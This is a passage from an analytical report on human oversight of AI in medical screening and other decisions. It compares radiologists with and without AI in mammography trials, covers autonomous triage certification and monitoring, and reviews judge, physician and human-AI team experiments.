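The radiologists often overruled the AI. Despite the instruction, they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in the riskiest group and dismissed about 400. Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign of how important it is that radiologists make the final decision, and follow-up partly supports them. Only 82 interval cancers appeared in the entire AI group, so at least about 318 of the dismissed women had no cancer that surfaced within two years. But up to 82 could have had one, so the dismissals may have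 spared many women a false alarm and also delayed a considerable number of diagnoses.

The main results also do not show how the AI would have done alone. If it had recalled every woman with a score of 10, it would have recalled 3,800, more than three times the radiologists' 1,110. If it had recalled only the riskiest group, it would have recalled 655. Judging either rule requires knowing how many of the 420 cancers it would have caught. That number could be calculated from the AI's scores, but it would probably overstate how well the AI would have done alone, because a high score may have led the radiologists to some of those cancers.

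Low-risk exams are the obvious ones to leave without a radiologist. In the Norwegian comparison of Transpara versions, the older version, which MASAI also used, gave scores of 7 or less to 32 cancers, which would have been cleared if no radiologist had read those exams. In a group the size of MASAI's, that would be about 14 cancers. Not all of them would be diagnosed before the next screen, but 14 is more than the whole difference in interval cancers between MASAI's two groups.

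### When radiologists choose which exams to read with AI

PRAIM, a German study, was more than four times as large as MASAI but was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists reading the exams. Two radiologists read each exam, and either could use ordinary software or an AI viewer from Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers. An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer.

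In PRAIM, the AI had two functions, each with its own threshold. It tagged the least suspicious 56.7% of exams as normal and acted as a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. Radiologists first read those most suspicious exams without any marks. An alert appeared only if they saw nothing suspicious, showing the area the AI had flagged and prompting them to reconsider. The workflow resembles the earlier German one in which the AI decided the outcome of exams it classified with high confidence, except that in PRAIM radiologists decided them all.

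After adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the group without AI, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rates were 3.74% with AI and 3.83% without it.

The adjustment was essential because the way radiologists used the software put too many easy exams in the AI group. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the list of exams before they opened any. Some read the tagged exams quickly in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult images and made consensus meetings easier.

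To correct for this, the researchers estimated each exam's propensity score, the probability that its particular radiologists would read it with AI, given whether it had the "normal" tag. They then used overlap weighting. An exam in the AI group counts in proportion to its probability of having been in the other group, and the reverse. In this invented example, two radiologists read 2,000 exams, half of them tagged normal. They use the AI viewer for 80% of the tagged exams and 40% of the others. They find cancer in 1.5% of the untagged exams and in none of the tagged ones, and the AI makes no difference:

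| | Read with AI | Read without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exams tagged normal | 800 | 200 |
| Other exams | 400 | 600 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, before weighting | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| Weight of each exam tagged normal | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weight of each other exam | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, after weighting | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Before weighting, the AI seems to cut detection by more than half. Weighting gives both groups the same mix of exams, and the false effect disappears. Such an analysis gives the most weight to radiologists who regularly used both viewers, and little to those who almost always or almost never used the AI.

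Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the other group, so more than half of the estimated gain comes from the weighting. The adjustment also reversed the recall result, since the AI group originally had the higher recall rate, 4.45% against 3.84%.

The gain stayed at 17.6% when the researchers added age, breast density and screening round to the model. They also ran a placebo analysis, in which the AI could have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. They concluded that no bias remained, but the confidence interval for the placebo ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so they could have missed a moderate bias. The propensity score also used only two categories, normal and not normal. If radiologists moved the most suspicious of the untagged exams to their usual software, the study would understate the benefit of the AI. PRAIM is good evidence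 that assisted reading finds more cancers in ordinary clinics, with five makes of machine and many radiologists, but MASAI's estimate is easier to trust because that trial was randomised.

PRAIM also lacks data on interval cancers, MASAI's main endpoint. Its researchers followed women for at least 200 days, long enough to complete most diagnoses after a recall but too short to count interval cancers. This gap matters because DCIS accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

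### What the German radiologists added to the AI

In PRAIM, the safety net showed 2,233 alerts in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. More than a third of these recalls revealed a cancer, compared with about 15% of recalls in general. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. The number of mistaken rejections is unknown because, as Eisemann and colleagues note, only follow-up can show whether these were sound decisions or missed chances to find cancer.

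It is easier to count the cases in which radiologists corrected the AI. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 exams as "normal". Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of the women with these exams, and 20 had cancer. That is about one correction per 7,700 tagged exams, with about 94 false alarms for each cancer found. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the tagged exams, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, and recalls 15% lower.

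This calculation is the closest any of these trials comes to evidence about removing the last reader, but it covers only the exams that the AI rated least suspicious. It also describes a hypothetical service, and it omits cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which would show up only in later follow-up.

The AI's "normal" tag may affect how many cancers radiologists find in the exams that receive it. Among exams that the AI rated normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the other group, where neither reader used the AI viewer. At the second rate, they would have found 36 cancers in the AI group instead of 20. Perhaps the tag reassured them, since their median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged exams and 30 seconds for exams with neither a tag nor an alert. But among women whose exams the AI rated normal, they recalled slightly more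 in the AI group than in the other group, which does not fit that explanation well. Radiologists chose which exams to read with AI, and the numbers of cancers are small, so the difference may have little to do with the tag. Still, a screening service should not assume that attentive readers could have found no more than 20 cancers.

### Larger trials in the United States and Britain

American radiologists usually read alone, so the uplift AI gives a single reader matters most there. PRISM, a randomised trial led jointly by two University of California medical centres, is meant to measure it. UC Davis Health (2025) announced a $16 million award for the trial from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, PRISM will include hundreds of thousands of mammograms and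 test whether AI helps radiologists read them more accurately. In a 2026 UCLA Health article, Hannah Milch, one of the trial's leaders, recalls how quickly clinics adopted early CAD. A similar trial before 2002 might have saved Medicare a good deal of money. But because PRISM tests AI as an aid to radiologists, its main result will again be how much the AI improves their reading.

The British trial, EDITH, is larger, and it started later than planned. The UK government's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* described it in 2025 as a test of whether AI can help catch cancers earlier, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported plans to use five AI products at 30 sites from that April. The University of Cambridge did not announce the first site, in Cambridgeshire, until 23 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026).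 In early December, The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported that recruitment had begun.

The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), sets out the design. EDITH is to include 660,000 women, and chance will decide which of three arrangements a centre uses on each clinic day:

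- Two people read each exam, as now.
- One person reads each exam and the AI replaces the second reader.
- The AI sorts the exams, so that one person reads those with a low likelihood of cancer and two read the others. Exams with a very high likelihood always go to arbitration.

Women whose exams the AI cannot process will get ordinary double reading but will still count in the group they were randomly assigned to. The result will therefore cover the whole service, including the exams that many tests on stored images leave out.

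The second arrangement closely resembles the London arbitration experiment, except that its decisions affect the women's care. If arbitrators again reject most of the AI's flags on cancers that nobody else has noticed, much of the AI's advantage will disappear. The trial's main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate, and the first analysis will come before interval cancers are known. Recruitment is due to run until November 2028, and the final analysis needs more than three years of follow-up or a second screening round, so the full results are unlikely before the end of 2031.

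At least one person will read every image in EDITH, and people will make every final decision, so the trial's main comparison cannot show what happens when nobody reads an exam. Near the end, however, the researchers plan to run the participating companies' AI systems on stored mammograms from the trial and measure each system's accuracy, including by type of machine and group of women. This smaller study will show how the systems perform alone on recent exams from the same services.

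## Studies and products that let the AI decide without a reader

In MASAI, PRAIM and EDITH, at least one person read every exam. Other researchers have come closer to testing an AI without a reader, by letting it clear exams in one version of the screening process while radiologists read the same exams in another. Since September 2026, European screening programmes have also been able to buy a product certified to clear mammograms without a human reader.

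The idea goes back to simulations on stored exams. In 2020, Swedish researchers simulated a service that assigned women to a "no radiologist" group if their AI score fell below a cut-off. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* gives the sample as 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without. According to AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, the AI could have cleared over 60% of the exams without missing any cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that a later Norwegian simulation on 30,724 tomosynthesis exams cut reading by about 70% but missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Simulations like these cannot show how radiologists would read the remaining exams, among which cancer is much more common.

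### Two pathways for every woman

In a paired trial, each woman's exam goes through both the ordinary pathway and the one with AI. When the AI clears an exam, the researchers count that decision as the AI pathway's result, but two radiologists still read the exam. If they find a cancer that the AI missed, the woman gets her diagnosis at once and the researchers learn of the error. Both pathways handle the same women, so chance differences between groups cannot distort the comparison.

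Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, describe a trial of this kind called AITIC. It included 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain. In the AI pathway, Transpara version 1.7, the program used in MASAI, cleared every exam with a score of 1 to 7. Two radiologists read the others with the AI's support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts:

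| | Two radiologists without AI | AI clears low scores, two radiologists read the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Exams without a human reading | 0 | 19,917 |
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI pathway needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 15.2% more cancers. It also recalled 14.8% more women, with a confidence interval from 9.0% to 20.6%. That whole interval is above the 5% increase the researchers had decided to tolerate, so the recall rate failed its noninferiority test. But Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reported that the recall rate had passed.

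The extra cancers came from the exams that radiologists read with AI, since leaving an exam unread can only lose cancers. The two pathways together found 252 cancers, 54 of them only in the AI pathway and 24 only in the ordinary one. Of those 24, 11 were on exams that the AI had cleared, and 13 were on exams that radiologists in the AI pathway read but did not act on. If the radiologists had also read the cleared exams and found those 11 cancers, the AI pathway would have found 239, or 21% more than ordinary reading instead of 15%. Someone who saw only the total could think that leaving exams unread had contributed to the gain, when it had made the gain smaller.

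Still, only 11 of the 252 cancers were among the exams the AI cleared. If it had cleared the same number of exams at random, about 160 would have been. Reading the cleared exams twice took 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each of the 11 cancers. At the 25 seconds that Norwegian radiologists typically take per reading, that is about 25 hours of work per cancer, and tomosynthesis takes longer. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably decide to use those hours for other work.

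The cleared exams probably contained more than 11 cancers, because only the ordinary readers could find cancers in them. These readers found 174 of the 228 cancers that the AI pathway detected, or 76%. If they caught the same share of the cancers in the cleared exams, those exams contained about 14. Most of the 11 were subtle, so the readers may well have missed a larger share.

Nine of the 11 cancers the AI cleared were on tomosynthesis exams, which made up less than half of the total. The AI cleared about one cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis exams and about one per 5,400 unread digital mammograms. Detection with tomosynthesis was still about the same in both pathways, so assisted reading must have found roughly as many other cancers as the AI pathway missed. Nearly all of the trial's net gain in detection and its extra recalls came from digital mammography.

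The recall rate may have been higher partly because the AI left radiologists with exams in which cancer was more common. About one in 47 of the exams they read in the AI pathway had a known cancer, compared with one in 124 of all exams. In VIPER, readers recalled more women as cancer became more common, and something similar could have happened here. Removing readers from some exams can therefore change how they read the rest.

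A paired trial cannot compare interval cancers between its two pathways. When the ordinary readers find a cancer that the AI cleared, doctors treat it, and nobody learns whether it would have caused symptoms before the next screen. The same is true of the 54 cancers that only the AI pathway found. Follow-up can reveal tumours that both pathways missed, but those are misses for both. AITIC therefore shows that the AI cleared at least 11 cancers, but not how many women a delayed diagnosis would have harmed.

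### An AI-only arm that still needed radiologists

ScreenTrustCAD, a paired trial in Stockholm, went further and calculated what would happen if an AI did the whole of the first reading. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and a program from the company Lunit each judge 55,581 exams without seeing one another's opinions. If any of the three flagged an exam, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then calculate the results for different combinations of first readers:

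| First reading by | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams flagged | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 |
| Women recalled after discussion | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 1,379 | 1,295 | 615 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 |

With the AI as the only first reader, the service would have found almost as many cancers and recalled 47% fewer women. The confidence interval for cancers found ran from 7% fewer to 4% more, well within the trial's 15% margin.

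These results are excellent, but they don't measure how the AI performs alone. Two radiologists discussed each of the 3,162 exams it flagged and dismissed 2,301 of them. Without that discussion, 5.7% of women would have been recalled, nearly twice the rate of ordinary double reading, instead of 1.5%. The AI decided alone only on the 52,419 exams it cleared. The full set of readers found 269 cancers, so at least 23 of the women it cleared had cancer.

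The radiologists in the discussion also had their colleagues' opinions, which an AI-only service would lack. At least one of the original radiologists had flagged the exam for 227 of the 246 cancers that the AI detected. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that, after discussion, radiologists recalled 4.6% of exams that only the AI had flagged, 38.6% of those flagged by the AI and one radiologist, and 82.6% of those flagged by the AI and both radiologists. Without those opinions, the group might have dismissed some of the 227 cancers.

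Dembrower and colleagues point to an effect in the opposite direction. If the group knew that two radiologists had seen nothing suspicious, it was probably more inclined to dismiss an AI flag, so the trial may have underestimated the AI. Both effects are plausible, and we cannot tell from the trial which is larger. The researchers also set the threshold so that the AI and one radiologist together would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists, and did not design it for an AI-only service.

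The discussion seems to have been strict about exams that only the AI flagged. Those 1,898 exams led to 87 recalls and 19 cancer diagnoses, so 22% of the recalled women had cancer. When a single radiologist was the only one to flag an exam, the group recalled 14.2% of the women, but only 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. The group might have found more cancers if it had recalled more of the women whose exams only the AI flagged. The AI may also have flagged fainter signs, which any radiologist would have trouble recognising. An analysis of interval cancers was not yet available when AuntMinnie reported these figures.

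GEMINI, the Aberdeen study, had very similar results. Reviewers recalled 4.1% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, and 20% of those recalled had cancer. The routine readers could not see the AI's output, so their results are a fair comparison. But de Vries and colleagues evaluated 17 workflows, and none let the AI clear an exam that nobody had read. In one simulation, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a woman did not need recall. This cut the number of readings by 37% and missed none of the cancers that routine screening had found. That is good evidence for replacing a second reader. To judge whether the AI could also replace the first reader, we would need to know how many cancers the first reader caught that the AI had cleared.

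In GEMINI, an error in an old computer system also kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, from reaching the AI. These women came to no harm because radiologists were reading every exam anyway. A service that had already reduced its staff would have had to find people to read thousands of extra exams.

### Clearing exams and recalling women are different tasks

An AI that clears exams has to leave very few cancers among them. It can be cautious and send many healthy women's exams to radiologists. In AITIC it sent them 36.4% of all exams, which is acceptable for this purpose. An AI that recalls women without a human decision has to flag very few healthy women, because each one it flags gets a false alarm. Recalling every woman whose exam the AI did not clear in AITIC would have meant about 7.6 times as many recalls as ordinary double reading.

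A program that reads worse than a radiologist overall may still be accurate enough to take over the easiest exams. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports results for the German workflow described earlier, which used an older version of PRAIM's software. When the AI decided every exam, its sensitivity was 84.6% and its specificity 91.3%, both lower than the average radiologist's 87.2% and 93.4%. When it cleared only the exams it rated most clearly normal and helped radiologists with the others, sensitivity was 89.8% and specificity 94.4%. It could have cleared 63% of the exams this way.

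Clearing exams is the easier task for the AI, but errors in clearing them are much harder for anyone else to notice. A screening service can count needless recalls within a few weeks, while a cancer in a wrongly cleared exam may go undetected for years.

### Europe's first certificate for clearing mammograms unread

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026), the Berlin company whose software was used in PRAIM, announced that it had received a European certificate for "autonomous triage" in organised screening. The certificate allows the AI to report exams it classifies as clearly normal without any radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist must read all remaining exams, so the AI is not allowed to recall anyone by itself. An earlier certificate, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara granted CE mark for AI breast imaging software*, covered the software's use as an independent second reader.

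Vara credits the new certificate largely to a monitoring system called ATMON. The company says ATMON sets the operating point for each site and tracks changes in mammography machines, system faults and daily performance. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, writes on the company's site that it also tracks the cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these signals moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Muff compares this to an autopilot handing control back to the pilots.

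A system like this could have caught the problem that Kelly and colleagues found in London, where the AI's recall rate was far too high from the start. Few of the studies described so far had a comparable safeguard. But Vara's announcement doesn't give the limits that trigger the stop or an estimate of how many cancers could be missed before then.

Vara cites PRAIM as its main published evidence. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM tested radiologists reading with AI, not the AI working alone as the certificate allows. MedTech Dive notes that Vara funded the study. The Next Web adds that an independent assessor (a "notified body") examined the product, though Vara has not named the assessor. The certificate may therefore rest on tests that are not public, but a screening programme has to judge the product mainly on published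 evidence.

The most relevant part of PRAIM is the group in which neither radiologist used the AI viewer. Eisemann and colleagues reported 25 cancers among the 107,164 exams in this group that the AI would have tagged as normal, or about one in 4,300. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 German screening exams a month. If the software tagged 56.7% of them as normal, as in PRAIM, and no radiologist read those, about 142,000 exams would go unread each month, including about 33 cancers that radiologists would have found. Newer versions of the software may do better.

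The safety net in PRAIM led to 204 diagnoses in 260,739 exams, far more than this. But a service can use the safety net and still have radiologists read every exam, so those diagnoses do not justify leaving exams unread. The argument for leaving them unread is that it saves time. Vara makes this argument, noting that about 97% of screening exams are normal and that radiologists are in short supply. Muff expects the certificate to give guideline writers something to assess and to make larger studies possible, but he does not expect programmes to adopt autonomous triage immediately.

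### Eye disease, tuberculosis and chest X-rays

Another field used AI without a reader before mammography did. The best evidence comes from IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after about four hours of training, and the AI gave its result without a doctor. Expert photographers also took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent centre in Wisconsin graded those images.

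This trial measured the AI's standalone performance in the setting where clinics would use it. The researchers tried to give everyone the reference test, whatever the AI's result, so they could count missed cases as well as false alarms. The AI identified 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance. An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on laboratory images, so a hospital that relied on the laboratory test would have overestimated the share of cases the AI would detect in clinics.

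The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, partly because of these results. The alternative was often no eye examination. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye exams. They also cite three studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% by the same standard. If half of patients attend, even an examination with 73% sensitivity identifies only about 36% of those with the disease. An AI in the clinic that misses one case in eight can still identify a much larger share.

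IDx-DR's accuracy also depends on which grading standard defines disease. In a Dutch study described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, its sensitivity was 91% under one standard and 68% under another. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the system is used to select patients for referral to a specialist, not to make the final diagnosis, and that its manufacturer accepts legal liability by contract.

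In 2021, the World Health Organization advised that computer-aided detection (CAD) software may replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis, or when deciding which patients need further tests. The recommendation was conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. Although the software's name suggests that it assists a reader, in these uses it works without one.

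According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the expert panel reached this advice after reviewing three independent evaluations of three programs, which used X-rays that the developers had not been able to train on. The evaluators set each program's threshold so that it found 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, then compared its specificity with that of human readers in the same studies. The results varied between places, but the ranges for software and human readers overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference between them.

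The panel also considered that many places have few radiologists and that doctors without special training often read the X-rays, so the software's advantage in practice could be larger than in the evaluations. A flag from the software leads to a laboratory test, which limits the harm of a false alarm. The main drawback was that the programs looked only for tuberculosis and would miss other lung diseases that a person might notice.

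Scott (2025) notes that the right threshold for screening whole communities, where tuberculosis is less common, is still unclear, but WHO (2025) kept its recommendation of the software. The original evidence covered three programs, and EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that WHO has since approved six.

ChestLink, from the company Oxipit, is closer to Vara's product. According to The Verge Today, it reports chest X-rays with no abnormalities by itself and sends the others to a radiologist. It has a CE mark, which signals that a device meets European safety standards but does not measure how many diseased lungs the software would report as normal. Oxipit argued that most X-rays in primary care are normal and that automating them would save radiologists' time. Another company, behold.ai, said it had clearance for similar software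 in 2020, but British regulators required a radiologist to evaluate all its decisions. Whether such software is allowed to work alone can therefore depend on the country.

Studies directly tested IDx-DR and the tuberculosis programs working alone, and these products are often used where no trained reader is available. Vara's software would replace two radiologists in a working service, but its main published study tested radiologists reading with its help. An AI that misses some cases can be a great improvement where nobody would have looked, but organised breast screening already has readers who find many of the cancers an AI would miss. A programme that removes those readers therefore needs a test of the AI alone that is at least as direct as the one for IDx-DR.

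### What disappears when nobody reads the cleared exams

We know about the 11 cancers that AI cleared in AITIC and the 25 in PRAIM only because radiologists read those exams. Once radiologists stop reading cleared exams, we can no longer use those exams to measure r, the share of the AI's misses that a reader would catch. By the time the missed cancers are found, a programme may have screened hundreds of thousands of women in the same way.

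The detection rate is a weak substitute. Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year and normally finds 120 cancers. If some change leads the AI to clear 10% of those cancers, the count falls to 108. Chance alone can easily move the yearly count by 20 in either direction, so nobody could detect the problem from one year's results. The recall rate would hardly change either, because only 12 fewer women would be recalled out of several hundred.

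Monitoring the share of exams that the AI clears works better when a new machine shifts all the scores. But that share can look normal even when the AI is worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, as it did for one make of machine in the Swiss study. ATMON's hardware tracking could help by alerting a site when its machines change, though a gradual change in the images or in the women who attend might not trigger an alert.

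A service could keep some of the feedback by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared exams, but the sample would have to be large because cancers are so rare among them. At the rate in PRAIM's group without AI, about four in five samples of 1,000 exams would contain no cancer that radiologists could find. Even if the AI missed cancers five times as often, about three in ten samples would still contain none.

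The next screening round would reveal some of the missed cancers, but the same AI would read those exams too. It may miss the same tumour again, whereas a different radiologist might notice it. Vara says its software can now compare up to three earlier exams, which should help with tumours that grow visibly between rounds.

The problem could also affect how developers improve the software. Eisemann and colleagues explain that Vara used the results of later screens to confirm that exams labelled normal in its training data were normal. If no radiologist reads the later exam either, the confirmation comes from the AI's own judgement, and a cancer it repeatedly misses could enter the training data as an example of a healthy breast.

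An automatic stop also requires radiologists who can take over. At AITIC's rates, returning to full double reading would suddenly require 2.7 times as many readings as before. A service that had used autonomous triage to manage with fewer radiologists would struggle to provide them, and exams would wait until it found enough readers.

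## Randomised experiments outside radiology: judges, physicians, programmers and AI agents

Experiments with judges and physicians also found that people's performance with an AI can differ from the AI's performance alone. This suggests that the difference is not specific to mammography, which could have been a special case because cancer is rare and radiologists read each exam in well under a minute. In one trial with a judge and another with physicians, AI hardly changed people's accuracy. Working alone, the AI did worse than the judge in the first trial and better than the physicians in the second.

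### A judge with and without a risk score

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment improves these decisions. It uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for bond or bail. For each case, the researchers randomly assigned whether the judge saw the ratings and the recommendation.

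The researchers analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, so these are interim results:

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Score recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Score recommended bail, judge gave a bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Score recommended a bond, judge set bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

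Showing the judge the score reduced the share of decisions that conflicted with it from 30.1% to 24.5%, but the judge set cash bail about equally often either way. A decision counts as a mistake if the judge sets bail for someone who would have caused no trouble on a bond, or gives a bond to someone who then does. The score had no significant effect on either kind of mistake, and the estimates were precise enough to make a large benefit unlikely.

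The score never decided a case in the trial, so, as in the screening example, the results can only set limits on how it would have done alone. Those limits were tight enough to show that the score would have set unnecessary bail more often than the judge, especially for non-white people. It would also have made more mistakes overall for new violent crime. This is unsurprising, because it recommended bail in more than a third of cases, and new violent crime followed in only 5%.

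Uplift in this trial was about zero, but the judge's oversight spared many people unnecessary bail. A county that treated the judge and the score as interchangeable because of the lack of uplift would have ended up with a much harsher system.

How much worse the score is than the judge depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake. For violent crime, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent crime. For missed court dates, the figure is 1.63. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as an unnecessary bail therefore cannot tell from this trial whether the judge or the score is better. But the data did not favour the score at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

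The researchers also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between bond and bail. It too would have set unnecessary bail more often than the judge, and it made more mistakes overall. This is weak evidence about what AI could do now, because Llama 3 is far behind current models, the researchers used only one prompt, and a judge at a hearing can learn things that the inputs leave out.

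Finally, the researchers examined when the judge should see the score. The best rule for predicting new crime was to show it only when nearly every risk was high, which would have cut the judge's error rate by only about one percentage point.

### Physicians who did worse than the chatbot they were using

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases based on real patients, and randomly chose which physicians could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Graders awarded points for a sensible list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

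The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases directly. Taken at face value, the uplift was two percentage points, and the oversight value (the score with GPT-4's help minus GPT-4's score alone) was minus 16.

Some of that gap came from how the physicians used the chatbot. Jonathan Chen, one of the researchers, told the *New York Times* that many treated it like a search engine and asked narrow questions, and only a few realised they could paste in the whole case. The researchers pasted in the whole case, with a carefully written prompt. The physicians' results with the chatbot therefore partly measure their skill with chatbots, which training could improve.

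The 92% also does not mean that GPT-4 could have replaced a physician in a clinic. Someone had already questioned and examined each patient, ordered tests and written down what mattered. The scoring rewarded thorough written reasoning, which a language model produces easily and a busy physician may skip. With only six cases, the result also depends a good deal on which ones happened to be chosen, as it did when researchers compared CAD with nine radiologists.

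Later trials found that AI assistance helped physicians more, but none showed that physicians using AI clearly outperformed the AI alone. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians how they would manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues tested a different form of collaboration, in which the clinician and the AI each assessed the case and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed.

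| Average diagnostic accuracy | |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who gave their opinion before the AI | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

A better way of working together raised uplift from two points in the first trial to between seven and ten. The physicians' oversight value may have been slightly negative, because the AI alone scored higher than both assisted groups, but its lead was not statistically significant.

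All these trials used models of the GPT-4 generation. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) reports that a newer OpenAI model, o1-preview, scored 97% on the cases from the first trial, but no physicians worked with it on those cases. Today's models are much stronger still, so physicians have less to correct on written cases, but researchers have to measure again for each model which correct answers physicians would overrule.

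The AI's advantage on written cases can disappear when it has to get the facts from a person. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 members of the British public what might be wrong in ten medical scenarios and where to seek help. Given the full scenario, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Users often left out important details or did not take up a correct suggestion. Because the user in this setting is the patient, a health service could not fix the problem by removing the user.

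### What 106 experiments show on average

The judge and the physicians are two points in a much larger literature. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, so that results from different tasks could be combined:

| | Average difference |
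|---|---|
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Team compared with the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI did better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that create content | +0.19 |

On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The first row shows a large average uplift, and someone who saw only that row would conclude that the two work well together.

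Oversight value, meaning how much better the team did than the AI alone, was clearly negative where the AI was better than people. It was positive where people were better, because the team outperformed the people and therefore the AI too. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to rely on the AI. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. The gain in creative tasks was uncertain, because only about one in ten results came from such tasks.

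These averages probably make teams look slightly worse than they are. They compare each team with the better of the human alone and the AI alone, and when the two are similar, the one that looks better in a small experiment may just have been lucky. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, and many measured accuracy, which treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. The averages don't show what a reviewer adds at a particular hospital or court. In Dane County, for example, the judge did better than the score, but seeing the score did not improve the judge's decisions.

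### Good test scores, slower programmers

In software, the gap was at first reversed, with strong results for AI alone and weak ones for people using it. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 62% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with automated tests to check each fix. Many people assumed that programmers with such a model would work much faster.

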